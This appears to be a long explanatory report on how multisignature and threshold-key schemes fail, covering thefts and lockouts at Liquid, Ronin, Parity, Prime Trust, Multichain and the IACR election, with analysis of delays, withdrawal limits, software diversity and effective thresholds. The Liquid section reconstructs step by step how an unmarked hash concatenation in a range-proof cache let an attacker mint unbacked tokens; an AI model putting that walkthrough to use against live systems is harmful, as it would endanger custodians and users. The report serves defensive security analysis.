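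An enforced delay could have helped in all four cases, because each theft began with a transfer of control that appeared on a public ledger. Bybit's staff needed half an hour to learn of a theft that took less than three minutes. If the wallet had waited a day before replacing its program, they would have had time to find the pending change and cancel it. Drift had no such delay after a change on 26 March, and the attackers struck six days later. The timing suggests that the change made the attackers' work easier, but does not prove that an earlier delay had been holding them back. QuiverCrypto says only that the attackers may have anticipated or influenced the change.

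A delay helps little if nobody checks pending requests. Bybit discovered the theft when ether went missing, which would not yet have happened during a delay. Someone would have had to read the pending request and recognize that it would change who controlled the wallet, perhaps using software that did not depend on Safe's website.

Delay can also do harm in emergencies, when a security council may need to act within minutes. One way to limit this harm is to let the council pause the service at once but make it wait before it can hand over the administrator's powers. An attacker who tricked the council into a pause would cause a lockout, which is usually easier to reverse than a theft.

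### Does routine approval breed inattention?

A common objection to human approval is that people stop reading what they approve regularly. If Bybit's executives made this kind of transfer every two to three weeks, they made it about 17 to 26 times a year. Radiant's developers also thought they were signing something routine, and they were used to failed transactions. Zhou told the New York Times that he should have paid more attention to security.

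These accounts fit the objection but are weak evidence for it, because nobody measured whether the signers read less carefully as the transfers became familiar. Inattention also can't explain everything, since Radiant's review and simulation missed the fraud, and the request on Zhou's device was hard to interpret even for someone who tried. Rivas and colleagues argue that blind signing is "highly likely to occur", so designers should plan for it.

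The objection counts against some remedies more than others. Comparing a long hash by hand every two weeks can itself become something signers do without looking. A limit in the wallet's program and an expiry date both work whether or not the signers are attentive. A delay still requires someone to pay attention, but that can be someone who does not approve transfers every two weeks.

Another response is to ask people for approval less often. Bybit could have let a program send limited amounts from the cold wallet to one fixed address and required the executives' approval only for anything else. The executives would then have had reason to treat any request as unusual and take time over it. An attacker might still trick or break into the program, but could steal no more than the limit unless the program could also change the address. PTI needs its officers only about once a quarter, so it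 can hold a long ceremony each time, but an exchange that moves money every few weeks would find that much harder.

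## How can automated signers all approve the same false request?

Servers that sign automatically don't misread a screen as a person might, but a single fault can make them all approve the same false request. On 6 September 2026, servers holding eleven of the Liquid Network's fifteen keys signed away about 4,000 bitcoin, worth some $320 million, or about 95 percent of the network's reserve. The thief paid with tokens that should never have existed, and the servers' shared software accepted them as genuine.

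### What Liquid's servers checked

Liquid is a blockchain for trading bitcoin faster and more privately than on Bitcoin's own ledger. It runs on Elements, open-source software that the company Blockstream develops. A user deposits bitcoin with a group of companies called the Liquid Federation and receives the same amount of a token called L-BTC. To withdraw, the user destroys L-BTC, and the Federation pays out bitcoin from its reserve.

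*Liquid Network* (Sawinyh, 2026) describes a system in which fifteen companies each run a signing server. The servers take turns proposing a new block of transactions every minute, and a block becomes final once eleven of them have checked and signed it. The servers also keep the keys to the bitcoin reserve in hardware security modules (HSMs), and paying out bitcoin also takes eleven signatures.

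Before paying, each server checks that someone has destroyed the right amount of L-BTC and that the money will go to an address on an approved list. The list guards against a thief who takes over eleven servers, and changing it takes three days. Ordinary users' addresses aren't on it, so they withdraw through a listed service such as SideSwap, which charges 0.1 percent.

According to Narula (2026), in *liquid hack*, the theft passed both checks because SideSwap was on the list and had destroyed the right amount of L-BTC on its customer's behalf. Neither check tested whether the L-BTC was genuine. The servers had already accepted the tokens as genuine when they accepted the block in which the tokens first appeared.

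### How the attacker created 4,000 tokens

Liquid hides each transaction amount by replacing it with a commitment, a number that fixes the amount without revealing it. Anyone can check that the commitments going into a transaction balance those coming out, but this check alone would let someone create money by using a negative amount. In Narula's example, someone spends 10 units and creates two outputs, one of −4,000 and one of 4,010. The outputs sum to 10, so the transaction balances, and the person abandons the negative output and keeps 4,010. Liquid therefore requires a range proof showing that each hidden amount isn't negative.

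Range proofs take a long time to check, so each server keeps a cache of proofs that have already passed. To record a proof, the server joins it end to end with the committed amount, the type of asset and the script, which sets the conditions for spending the output, and stores a hash of the result. If the same hash comes up again, the server skips the check.

The flaw was that nothing marked where one piece ended and the next began. If the pieces are 12 and 34, joining them gives 1234, but so does joining 123 and 4. CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis* (2026) reconstructs how the attacker exploited this:

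1. The attacker sent a valid transaction with a genuine range proof of 4,166 bytes. Its script contained data prepared for a second transaction.
2. The servers checked the proof and stored the hash of the four pieces, which came to 4,301 bytes in all.
3. The attacker sent the second transaction, with an invalid output. Its "proof" was the genuine one plus the next 68 bytes from the first transaction, and its other three pieces were the rest of those bytes.
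4. The four new pieces joined up into the same 4,301 bytes and so had the same hash. The servers found it in the cache and accepted the output without checking the proof.

Elements deletes a cached result after using it to check a block, so CertiK infers that the attacker sent another valid copy in the minute before the false transaction, but it has not found that copy. Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack* found 68 identical range proofs that the attacker had placed on Liquid over 14 hours, and suggests they were meant to fill the servers' caches.

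In its September incident report, Liquid also traced the theft to cached range proofs and said that nobody had hacked the operators or compromised a key, according to The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026). Narula points out that mathematically proving only the cryptographic code correct would not have revealed the flaw, because the mistake was in how the surrounding software stored the results.

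### A repair that introduced the flaw

The cache had an older weakness because its hash covered only the proof and the amount, although the asset and the script also affect whether a proof is valid. On 3 August a Blockstream engineer wrote a repair that added the asset and the script to the hash but didn't mark the boundaries between the pieces of data. CertiK found that the attacker's data produce matching hashes under the repaired formula but not under the old one.

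Bitquery, however, says that everyone was running the April release of Elements, which did not contain the repair. If CertiK's reconstruction is correct, this can't be true of the signing servers, because at least eleven of them must have accepted the false tokens. CertiK notes that the versions those servers ran are not public. Narula also reports that computers on the network ran different versions and that the older versions lacked the flaw.

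The dispute over versions affects what kind of common cause this was. According to CertiK, a recent change from one supplier had reached at least eleven servers before anyone noticed its mistake. Gizmodo's *Hackers Drain $320 Million From Bitcoin’s Liquid Network* (2026) quotes a critic who said that every member had to install updates for itself but none had checked them. Installing updates separately lets each company refuse one, but this protects the network only if some companies have the skill and time to find a reason to reject it.

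### The member whose software rejected the block

About 36 minutes passed between the creation of the false tokens and the payment.

| Time on 6 September 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:53 p.m. | Liquid's servers accept the block with the false tokens |
| 2:06 p.m. | SideSwap requests 3,996 bitcoin for its customer |
| 2:28 p.m. | the Federation pays, and SideSwap forwards the money |
| 4:01 and 4:48 p.m. | the servers sign further withdrawals, together worth about 5 bitcoin |
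| 6:23 p.m. | an independent researcher raises the alarm |
| 6:30 p.m. | the attacker writes "we are whitehats" on Bitcoin's ledger |
| 7:58 p.m. | mempool.space publishes an alert |
| 8:25 p.m. | Liquid announces the incident |

The software of one Federation member, mempool.space, rejected the block with the false tokens, so its copy of Liquid's ledger stopped at the previous block. It may have been running an older version without the flaw. Or, as Sawinyh suggests, computers with the same software could disagree if only some had the earlier proof in their caches. Either way, mempool.space differed from the servers by luck, since nobody had designed the difference as a safeguard.

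The rejection could not stop the payment, because the servers already had the eleven signatures they needed. It also didn't lead to an early warning. Mempool.space published its alert six hours later, because its audit had detected bitcoin leaving the reserve. The stalled ledger was evidence of a problem more than half an hour before the money left, but Liquid had no rule for delaying a withdrawal over such a disagreement.

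Disagreements can also be false alarms. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network* reports that in January, mempool.space's site briefly showed only 3,463 bitcoin backing 4,199 L-BTC, and that Blockstream's chief executive, Adam Back, blamed outdated software on mempool.space's side. An operator who has seen one such mismatch prove harmless may be slower to act on the next.

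Blockstream's explorer, a website for inspecting the ledger, did not reveal the shortfall. Liquid hides amounts, so the site could not add up the tokens in circulation. Instead, it subtracted recorded withdrawals from recorded deposits. After the theft, this gave about 197 L-BTC against 197 bitcoin in the reserve, so Liquid looked fully backed even though honest users still held about 4,200 L-BTC. The calculation assumed that nobody could create L-BTC without depositing bitcoin, but the attacker had just done so.

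### Two months of recovery

The attacker returned 3,400 bitcoin the next day and kept about 598, or 15 percent, then demanded a reward of 10 percent. Blockstream refused and called the act theft, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Adam Back's Blockstream fights for USD 50 million after Liquid hack* (2026). COINTURK's Turkish news report *Liquid saldırganları 82 gün sonra 10 BTC’yi CoinJoin’a taşıdı* says that on 28 November the attacker moved the remaining bitcoin and put 10 of them into transactions that mix several users' money to make it harder to trace, which is hard to reconcile with the attacker's claim to be a white hat.

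As at Ronin, the theft led to a liveness failure when Liquid stopped producing blocks early on 7 September. On 9 September, Blockstream released a corrected version of Elements that records the length of each piece of data before the piece itself, and blocks resumed later that day. The Block reported that user transactions resumed on 10 September, while Narula noted on 18 September that only some functions had resumed and users still could not withdraw.

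On 20 October Liquid said it had resumed operations and was in the final stages of recovery, according to Whale Alert's *Liquid Network Resumes Operations After Hackers Stole 4,000 Bitcoin From Federation Wallet* (2026). SideSwap reopened withdrawals that day but paid them from its own bitcoin. Blockstream then put 600 bitcoin into the reserve, and on 3 November the Federation announced that L-BTC was fully backed again. Withdrawals directly from the Federation were still restricted, according to another Turkish report, *Liquid saldırı sonrası Bitcoin açığını kapattı*.

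### False data at KelpDAO

Signers can also fail together when their software works correctly but the data they receive are false. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents a claim on deposited ether. In April 2026 an attacker got KelpDAO's bridge to act on a false message. Sawinyh identifies the weak point as the bridge's single verifier, the service that confirms what has happened on the other blockchain. The verifier relied on data sources that the attacker had compromised.

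A thief can get a false statement signed without stealing the verifier's key. If the verifier queries a server to check whether a deposit has taken place and the server falsely confirms it, the verifier signs a false statement even though it is working correctly. A second verifier helps only if it gets its information elsewhere, for example from its own copy of the ledger. If five verifiers query the same server, the effective threshold is one, because compromising that server is enough to get all five signatures.

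The parties disputed who was responsible. Two decisions made the theft possible, and blame for one doesn't excuse the other. The verifier's operator had to make sure its data were reliable, and whoever configured the bridge chose to require only one verifier's approval. Better data sources would have made the false message less likely, and a second, independent verifier could have stopped it even after the first approved it.

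### Binance and Chainflip

On 29 October 2026 a thief reportedly took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The payments had valid signatures, but there was no evidence that a key had leaked. The attacker may have got false requests into Binance's signing system, as at Liquid, or may have copied a key without leaving traces.

A threshold signature doesn't reveal how many parties signed, so only evidence from Binance's own systems could show whether it had split its signing key. Even a split key would have offered little protection if one program had sent every party the same false request and each had signed it automatically.

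Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies across blockchains, uses a 100-of-150 scheme, by far the largest among these cases. It has not published the cause of its November 2026 incident, so the incident is not yet evidence for or against a role for shared software. If false signatures were involved, a common cause is more likely than a thief defeating 100 independent operators one by one. But the fault may not have involved the signers, as in the Ronin upgrade of 2024.

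### Why more keys do not help

Narula writes that Liquid could have had 10,000 or 100,000 signing servers without being meaningfully safer from this attack. A higher threshold makes it harder to steal enough keys one by one, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a flaw in shared software. If there is a 1 percent chance per year that someone exploits such a flaw, that chance stays the same even if the threshold rises to fourteen or the system adds a thousand servers with the same software.

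To reduce that risk, some servers would need software without the same flaws. The effect of a flaw would then depend on how many servers use the flawed version. The table shows this for Liquid's 11-of-15 rule, assuming only one version is at fault at a time.

| Servers on each version | If one version accepts a false request | If one version rejects a valid request |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | the network pays | the network halts |
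| 12 and 3 | it pays if the 12 are at fault | it halts if the 12 are at fault |
| 8 and 7 | it does not pay | it halts |
| 4, 4, 4 and 3 | it does not pay | it continues |

A single faulty software version cannot cause a theft if each version runs on at most ten servers, one fewer than the threshold, which requires two versions. The network can keep running without four servers, so it can also survive the failure of one version if each runs on at most four, which requires four versions.

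These versions must also be independent in practice. Programmers working from the same specification can make the same mistake, and two programs may use the same library of ready-made code for range proofs. Different programs can also fail together if they read the same false data, as KelpDAO's case suggests.

### The price of different software

Maintaining several versions of the signing software would be expensive. Each additional version needs programmers who understand Liquid's cryptography and can implement every rule change exactly as the others do, for as long as the network runs. Even one version can be hard to maintain. According to Protos, the public code for Liquid's signing servers had not changed since April 2024, though there may have been unpublished work.

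Different versions can also differ on which transactions are valid and halt the network without any attack. Liquid produces about 526,000 blocks a year. If two versions differed on one block in a million, a network split eight to seven would halt about once every two years. If they differed on one block in ten thousand, it would halt about once a week. Minor settings can cause such differences. Liquid Network's *Liquid Hard Fork Diagnostic Report*, which covers an earlier upgrade, describes a patch that set a limit in the block-signing software to the value the existing blockchain used.

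For Liquid, rare halts do not outweigh the benefit of running two versions of the software. If the signers had been split eight to seven between software with and without the flaw, the false block would have been at least three signatures short. The network would have stopped while people investigated, but the reserve would have been untouched. In September 2026, the network lost almost all its bitcoin and still stopped for more than two days. The balance might be different for a service where a stoppage could endanger lives, and two versions without a way to resolve disagreements could be worse than one.

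An easier option is to install updates in stages. If CertiK is right about the flaw, keeping five servers on the April release would have left only ten to accept the false block, one fewer than needed. But the April release had the older weakness in its cache, and attackers could use the public repair to find it. Delaying an update protects against new mistakes but leaves known ones in place, so staging works better for routine changes than for urgent security repairs.

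Limits on withdrawals are simpler still. SideSwap later acknowledged that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals. At Liquid, a size limit applied before signing would have held up a request for 95 percent of the reserve, giving people time to ask why mempool.space's ledger had stopped. Sawinyh doubts that a pause for unusually large payments would have saved anything, since the thief took the money in one transaction, but that reasoning applies to an alarm that goes off after the reserve has fallen, not to a limit checked before signing.

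Having that time helped limit the losses from a flaw in Litecoin, another cryptocurrency. In March 2026 someone exploited the flaw to create unbacked coins in the part of Litecoin that hides amounts. The miners, who produce Litecoin's blocks, coordinated to stop the coins from moving. The *Litecoin MWEB Security Incident Postmortem* reports that the person responsible kept 850 of the roughly 85,000 coins as an agreed reward, and that the rest were recovered, apart from a tiny fee.

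A withdrawal limit needs to work independently of the software whose mistakes it is meant to contain. Liquid's HSMs could enforce one without checking whether any L-BTC is genuine, because the amount of a bitcoin payment is visible on Bitcoin's ledger. But honest customers would have to wait for someone to review their large withdrawals.

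## What happens when too few keys can be found?

A lockout need not begin with a lost key. In two of four lockouts between 2017 and 2025, nobody had mislaid one.

### The library that Parity's wallets shared

Parity Technologies made a multisignature wallet for Ethereum. Each wallet was a small contract that held the money and passed every instruction to a second contract, the library, which contained most of the program. Each wallet had its own keyholders and m-of-n rule, but hundreds of wallets relied on the same library.

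Parity deployed the library on 20 July 2017, the day after thieves took $32 million from wallets that used an earlier version. In passages of its post-mortem that Sophos quotes, the company explained that it had changed as little as possible of the original wallet code, which several teams had audited. As a result, the library was still a complete wallet in its own right. It had a set-up function that made the first caller its owner, and a self-destruct function for retiring a wallet. HackerNoon's *Parity Wallet Hack 2* describes what a user called devops199 did with them on 6 November, while experimenting with the July exploit:

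1. The user called the set-up function, which Parity had never run on the library, and became its owner.
2. As owner, the user called the self-destruct function, which removed the library from the ledger.
3. The wallets still held their ether and the keyholders still had their keys, but the code for sending money was gone.

Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has no intention of splitting Ethereum over 513000 stranded ETH* reports that the user, who discussed the flaw on GitHub, claimed to have caused the freeze by accident. The freeze affected 587 users, Finance Magnates' *Parity* reports, and locked up about 513,000 ether, then worth around $150 million.

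Anyone could have done the same on any of the preceding 109 days. In August a contributor had suggested that the library should run its set-up function automatically. According to Parity's post-mortem, quoted at length in Crowdfund Insider's *Parity Publishes Post Mortem on devops199 Hack that Froze $172 Million*, the company considered this a convenience and left it for a later update. *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*, by the law firm Proskauer, instead describes the suggestion as a warning of exactly this danger that Parity failed to heed. Parity could have removed the vulnerability by calling the set-up function once itself.

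The size of a wallet's quorum made no difference. A 2-of-3 wallet and a 5-of-9 wallet would both have frozen, even with every key working. PTI's jammed safe of February 2020 had a similar effect, but a locksmith could drill it open. Parity's users had no such remedy, because the library's address was fixed in each wallet and they could not point the wallet to a new copy.

### Prime Trust's old wallet

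Prime Trust, a custodian in Nevada, held more than $3.8 billion in cryptocurrency and cash at its peak for other companies and their customers. In March 2018 it created several cold wallets, one of which became known as the 98f Wallet after the last characters of its address. Signers needed hand-held devices to approve a payment. An owner can rebuild lost keys from backup phrases, and Prime Trust had its phrases engraved on steel, according to 404 Media's *The Wallet Event*, which quotes a court declaration by the interim chief executive, Jor Law.

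*Plot Twist* (2023), a news report, calls the company's wallet a multisignature wallet, and Blockworks' *Prime Core fell victim to mismanagement, felt ‘ripple effect’ from crypto winter* mentions multiple signers. The number of keys needed to sign (m) and the total number of keys (n) do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many keys the company had to lose before the wallet locked.

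In 2019 Prime Trust started moving its assets to a platform run by Fireblocks, and in early 2020 it believed it had finished, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *In re Prime Core Technologies Inc*. In January 2021 it again gave customers deposit addresses for the old wallet, which the court calls inadvertent. Nevada's regulator said that new managers had brought the old addresses back because they had trouble creating new wallets on the platform, according to Unchained's *Prime Trust Can't Access $45 Million in Legacy Wallet* (2023).

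Whichever is right, nobody made sure that the company could still withdraw money. Sending money to a wallet takes only its address, so deposits kept arriving for months with no sign of trouble. Withdrawing a few dollars first would have revealed the problem before any customer's money was at risk. The analytics firm Arkham put the loss of access at around January 2020, because the wallet made its last outgoing payment then. But that payment shows only that the keys still worked at the time, and they could have been lost at any point in the next two years.

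In December 2021, a customer asked to withdraw more ether than Prime Trust had on the new platform. Employees turned to the old wallet and found that the company could no longer open it. Over the following months the company spent $76.4 million on replacement ether, and for months it did not tell regulators or customers about the lockout. According to Law's declaration, employees bought the ether with money from customer accounts. *Plot Twist* adds that about $20 million in ether went into the wallet after the company knew it was inaccessible, for reasons that remain unclear.

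In June 2023 Nevada asked a court to put Prime Trust into receivership. *Nevada seeks to impound assets of a crypto wallet firm* (Kharif, 2023) reports that the company owed clients over $156 million and had about half that. It filed for bankruptcy on 14 August, with assets worth $38.9 million stuck in the wallet. After hearings in February 2025, the bankruptcy court found that Prime Trust had mixed its customers' money so thoroughly that nobody could trace whose was whose, so customers had to share what was left as creditors. *Cleary Submits Amicus Brief on Behalf of Blockchain Association, SIFMA, and FIA* (Cleary Gottlieb, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company's litigation trust was still suing a former customer, Strike, over money transferred before the bankruptcy.

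The lockout was one of several causes of the collapse. Law also described heavy spending and an $8 million loss when the cryptocurrency Terra failed. But by using other people's money to cover up the lockout, the company spread the loss to customers who had never used the old wallet.

### How one account locked and emptied Multichain

Multichain was a bridge whose servers jointly produced threshold signatures. Most of what is public about its collapse comes from a July 2023 statement by its own team, reproduced on Binance's website. Reports of the collapse do not give the threshold.

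| Date in 2023 | Event, according to the team |
|---|---|
| 21 May | police take the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home |
| 4 June | with his family's help, the team gets into his home computer to repair stuck transactions |
| 7 July | someone moves users' assets to unknown addresses |
| 9 July | Zhaojun's sister moves the remaining assets to preserve them |
| 13 July | police detain the sister |
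| 14 July | the team announces that Multichain is closing |

After the detention, the team contacted the operators of the signing servers and learned that their access had been revoked. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to. Police had also taken his computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases, according to The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China*.

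Cryptonewz (2023) reports that the team at first kept the bridge running with its remaining access and the sister's help, but the usual signers could not log on to repair faults. Then more than $130 million was moved out. The sister told the team that the cloud platform showed a login from an address in Kunming, China, followed by transfers from the bridge.

Nobody has publicly established who logged in. Blockworks' *Multichain* reports a statement in which the team held Zhaojun and his sister responsible for the outflow. Other reports of that statement distinguish the 7 July transfers to unknown addresses from the sister's transfer two days later, which the team described as a rescue. All these accounts rely on the team, which relied partly on what the sister told it.

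The single account explains both failures, whoever used it. Suppose a bridge has ten servers and a threshold of six. A thief should have to take over six servers, and a lockout should happen only if five are lost. If all ten run under one person's account, losing that person can lock everyone else out, and anyone who gets into the account can produce a quorum. Multichain's arrangement was in effect no better than a single key. If each operator had rented its own server, the bridge would have lost at most one when Zhaojun was detained.

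ForkLog reports that the team couldn't even take down the bridge's website because it had no access to the domain name account. After the CEO's sister was detained, the team said the status of the assets she had moved was uncertain. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) put those assets at about $220 million.

### The cryptologists who could not count their votes

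The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) is the academic society of people who design such schemes. In 2025 its members voted online for three directors, a president, a vice president, a treasurer and a secretary. The IACR scheduled voting from 13 October to 14 November and used Helios, a system that encrypts votes and lets people verify the election cryptographically (IACR, 2025).

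Three members of the election committee served as trustees, each with a private key, and all three had to contribute a decryption share to reveal the result. One of them, Moti Yung, permanently lost his key, so nobody could read the result even though voting had gone ahead as planned. *When your security is too secure*, a mailing-list post that reproduces the association's announcement, calls the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

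The association had chosen the 3-of-3 rule so that no two trustees could secretly work out the result or read individual votes. Heise's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The association switched to 2-of-3 for the rerun. The table compares the two rules, assuming each trustee independently has a 1 percent chance of losing the key and a 1 percent chance of being willing to collude.

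| Rule | Chance that lost keys block the count | Chance that enough trustees would collude |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

On these numbers, the change makes a lockout a hundred times less likely and collusion about three hundred times more likely. It can still be the better choice, because collusion was so unlikely under the old rule that some protection against it could be spared. The old rule also let any trustee cancel an election by claiming to have lost a key, which the others could not have disproved.

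Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. Turner reports that the association also promised clearer written procedures for trustees. It scheduled the new vote for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and the same list of voters, according to NDTV's *World's top crypto experts lose key to their own election results*. The lockout delayed the election by about five weeks and caused the association some embarrassment. The encrypted votes were lost, but the association could ask the voters to vote again.

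### Recovery paths as ways around the quorum

A contract that counts signatures has no information about why one is missing. The keyholder may have lost the key, died, refused to sign, or never heard about the request. A rule that lets someone else act when keyholders are unable to sign will therefore also let that person act when keyholders refuse.

| Recovery path | When it works | Who can use it without the normal quorum |
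|---|---|---|
| replacing keyholders | while at least m keys remain | nobody |
| Liquid's emergency keys | after coins have stayed in place for about 56 days | two of three backup keyholders |
| social recovery | when the owner has lost access | the people the owner chose |
| changing the ledger's rules | if those who run the ledger agree | those who run the ledger |
| none | never | nobody |

Replacing keyholders is the safest option because the old quorum has to approve the new keys, but it is also the first option to become unavailable. Owners of a 3-of-5 wallet can replace two lost keys, but once a third is lost they cannot replace any. They have to notice the early losses before they lose a third key, and Prime Trust did not.

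Spare keys can delay a shortage. The CryptoCurrency Certification Consortium's custody standard (2024) includes a redundant key for recovery, and backup keys that are encrypted, sealed against tampering and protected from environmental damage. It also covers spreading keys across places and organizations. Prime Trust's steel plates would have survived a fire, but that didn't help when nobody knew where they were. A regular check like PTI's yearly inventory of recovery shares would have revealed that they were missing.

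The Liquid Network normally needs eleven of fifteen signatures to pay out bitcoin. According to Protos, two of three backup keys are enough once a coin has stayed unmoved for 8,064 blocks on Bitcoin's ledger, or about 56 days. As long as eleven keyholders are available, they can keep the backup keys from becoming usable by sending the coins back to their own reserve, which restarts the count. If five of the fifteen lose their keys, the remaining ten can't move the coins, and the backup keyholders can recover each coin once its wait ends.

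No request exists at Liquid until this delay ends, whereas reviewers in Ronin's seven-day review of large withdrawals had a pending request to examine. The delay only tests whether the normal quorum is still active, and the quorum can fail that test through neglect. In 2020 the developer James Prestwich reported that the delay had expired for some of Liquid's coins because the network had not moved them in time. The effective threshold for those coins had dropped from eleven signatures to two, although no keys had been lost or stolen. The thief of September 2026 got eleven signatures by the normal route and so did not need the emergency path.

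Social recovery relies on people the owner trusts. Safe, the company whose website misled Bybit's executives, offers a version in which the owner chooses recoverers who can replace lost keys. The owner can appoint several and require, for example, two of three to agree, according to Blockworks' *Safe social recovery eases private key management*.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gets a similar result with an ordinary multisignature wallet. In a testimonial on Safe's website, he advises owners to hold some of the keys themselves, but too few to block recovery, and to give the rest to people they trust. In a 4-of-7 wallet, that means keeping no more than three. If the owner loses all three, the other four keyholders can still move the money to a new wallet. They could also move it to a wallet of their own at any time. Changing the numbers doesn't remove this risk, because the other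 keyholders can only rescue an owner who has no keys left if they can move the money without the owner.

Buterin proposes keeping the keyholders' identities secret, even from one another, so that they can't easily conspire. This also makes honest recovery harder. If the owner dies, someone else has to know who the keyholders are, and that person could also bring them together for a theft.

Another option is for the contract to delay recovery and let anyone with one of the owner's keys cancel it during the delay. An owner who still has a key can then stop a false recovery. If nobody cancels, that is some evidence that the keys are really lost. The test is imperfect, since an owner may be ill or travelling when a false recovery begins, and a thief who has stolen the owner's keys can cancel a genuine one.

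Many wallets have no recovery path. The law firm Walkers warns in *Multisig Purpose Trusts* (2025) that their assets may become permanently inaccessible once too few keys remain. But having no backup keyholder also means there is nobody in that role to bribe or threaten. This tradeoff suits an election that members can hold again much better than a custodian's wallet that holds customers' savings.

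### Why a frozen contract is harder to replace than a root key

If PTI loses the root key, it can issue another, and resolver operators can choose to trust it. The owners of a frozen wallet can also create new keys, but these can't move the money, because the ledger releases it only under the old contract. The money can then be freed only if the people who run the ledger's computers change its rules, which Parity tried to persuade them to do.

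In December 2017 Parity proposed four variants of a rule that would revive self-destructed contracts. Hacking Distributed's *Ether Resurrection* (2017) points out that the creator of any destroyed contract could then have put different code in its place. The rule would have helped Parity's users, but it would also have given many other people a power that nobody had agreed to. For instance, someone who had destroyed a contract that still held other people's tokens might have replaced it with a version that paid the tokens to himself.

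Afri Schoedon, a Parity employee, then drafted a narrower proposal, *EIP-999*, which would have restored only the one library, in a corrected version that nobody could take over or destroy. It covered 513,774.16 ether, worth about $260 million by then. The Ethereum developer Nick Johnson supported it in CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune*. He favored helping people recover funds if the cost was low relative to the sum, the owner was clear and the funds were definitely stuck, and he thought this case met all three conditions.

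Opponents in the online discussion of *EIP-999* mostly did not dispute those facts. One wrote that the wallets' designers had chosen a permanent link to the library and should live with the result. Another argued that any rescue decided outside the ledger was open to bribery and extortion, and that Parity had a huge financial incentive to get its way. A third said that people who wanted reversible transactions could build them into their own applications, and cited a vote by ether holders as evidence that the proposal was too contentious. The proposal failed, and Parity said it had no intention of splitting Ethereum over the money.

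Johnson had the better case on this freeze, because the repair would have returned each wallet to its own keyholders under its own m-of-n rule, without overriding any quorum. The opponents worried about later cases. If the people who run a ledger can be persuaded to rewrite one contract for a good reason, others will try to persuade them with worse reasons. Every wallet's quorum then depends on the judgment of the people who run the ledger as well as on its own keyholders.

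Disagreement among operators also does less damage when PTI replaces a root key than when a ledger changes its rules. A resolver operator who is slow to install the new trust anchor affects only that resolver's users, and only until the operator installs it. If some ledger operators reject a rule change that others adopt, the ledger can split into two, each with its own record of who owns what. Losing a root key also locks up no money, because resolvers need the key only for future signatures, whereas losing a wallet key makes the money in the wallet inaccessible.

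Designers can give a contract similar flexibility if they do it in advance, by letting some group replace its code or keys. If Parity's wallets had let their owners choose a new library, the freeze would have been a brief inconvenience. But whoever can replace the code can also remove the rule that requires a quorum, as Ronin's August 2024 upgrade did by accident.

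## How many independent parties does a quorum have?

Nine keys protected the Ronin bridge and fifteen protected Liquid's reserve, but in each case one fault was enough to produce a quorum. The owners could have found this out beforehand by listing what each key depended on.

### Finding the smallest set of faults

1. For every key, list what its use depends on: the person who controls it, that person's employer, the site, the signing device, the software, the source of information about requests, any government that could compel the holder, and any delegated permissions.
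2. Find the smallest set of dependencies that would give an attacker m approvals. The size of that set is the effective threshold.
3. Find the smallest set whose loss would leave fewer than m usable keys. Its size is the number of faults that can cause a lockout.

Steps 2 and 3 can give different answers because some faults can block a signature but not produce one, and others can do the reverse. A power cut can only stop a key from signing. A delegated permission can produce a signature, but losing the permission doesn't disable the key. With a dozen keys, a person can usually find both sets by hand. For a longer list, a program can try all of them, since twenty dependencies have only about a million combinations.

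The table applies this to Ronin in March 2022, when the bridge needed five of nine signatures. It again assumes that four separate organizations ran the remaining four validators.

| Party | Keys it could get signatures from | Keys lost if it stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| Sky Mavis | 5 | 4 |
| Axie DAO | 1 | 1 |
| each of the other four operators | 1 | 1 |

Sky Mavis held four keys and could get the fifth signature it needed through the permission that Ronin described in its post-mortem, so the effective threshold was one party. A lockout also required the loss of five keys. Losing Sky Mavis's four would not have been enough, because Axie DAO's validator could still sign for itself, so two parties would have had to lose keys.

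### What one shared fault does to the odds

Suppose a quorum requires five of nine keys, and a thief has a 5 percent chance of compromising any given key in a year, independently of the others. There are 126 ways to choose five keys from nine, so the chance of getting exactly five is 126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.000032. Including six or more raises the chance to about 0.000033, or one in 30,000. If a single breach yields five approvals and has a 5 percent chance of happening, the thief is roughly 1,500 times more likely to reach the quorum.

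The 5 percent figure is illustrative, and the ratio depends heavily on it. At 1 percent, the shared breach is about 820,000 times more likely than five independent thefts, and at 20 percent, only about ten times more likely. As the owners guard each key better, more of the remaining risk comes from whatever the keys have in common.

If Sky Mavis and Axie DAO had revoked the permission, a thief would have needed to compromise Sky Mavis and at least one of the five other validators. Using the same figures, the probability of that is 0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁵), or about 0.011. This is less than a quarter of the risk with the permission in place, but still about 340 times the risk with nine independent keys, because Sky Mavis would still have held four keys.

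### The root key and Liquid

Four of the operator's staff could sign with the root key by forcing open the officers' boxes, so the key's effective threshold is four people but only one organization. The operator could also block signing by closing both sites, whereas the officers could only delay it. Both sites are in the United States, so a single government could put legal pressure on the operator at either.

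Fifteen companies held Liquid's keys. Eleven of them had to approve a payment, so any five could block one. A single software fault could cause or block a payment if at least eleven servers ran the faulty version. Two backup keyholders together could also pay out coins that had not moved for about 56 days.

| Scheme | Nominal threshold | Fewest faults that produce a quorum | Fewest faults that block one |
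|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | 1 (Sky Mavis) | 2 (Sky Mavis and one other operator) |
| Root key | 3 of 7 officers | 1 (the operator) | 1 (the operator) |
| Liquid, September 2026 | 11 of 15 | 1 (the signing software) | 1 (the signing software) |

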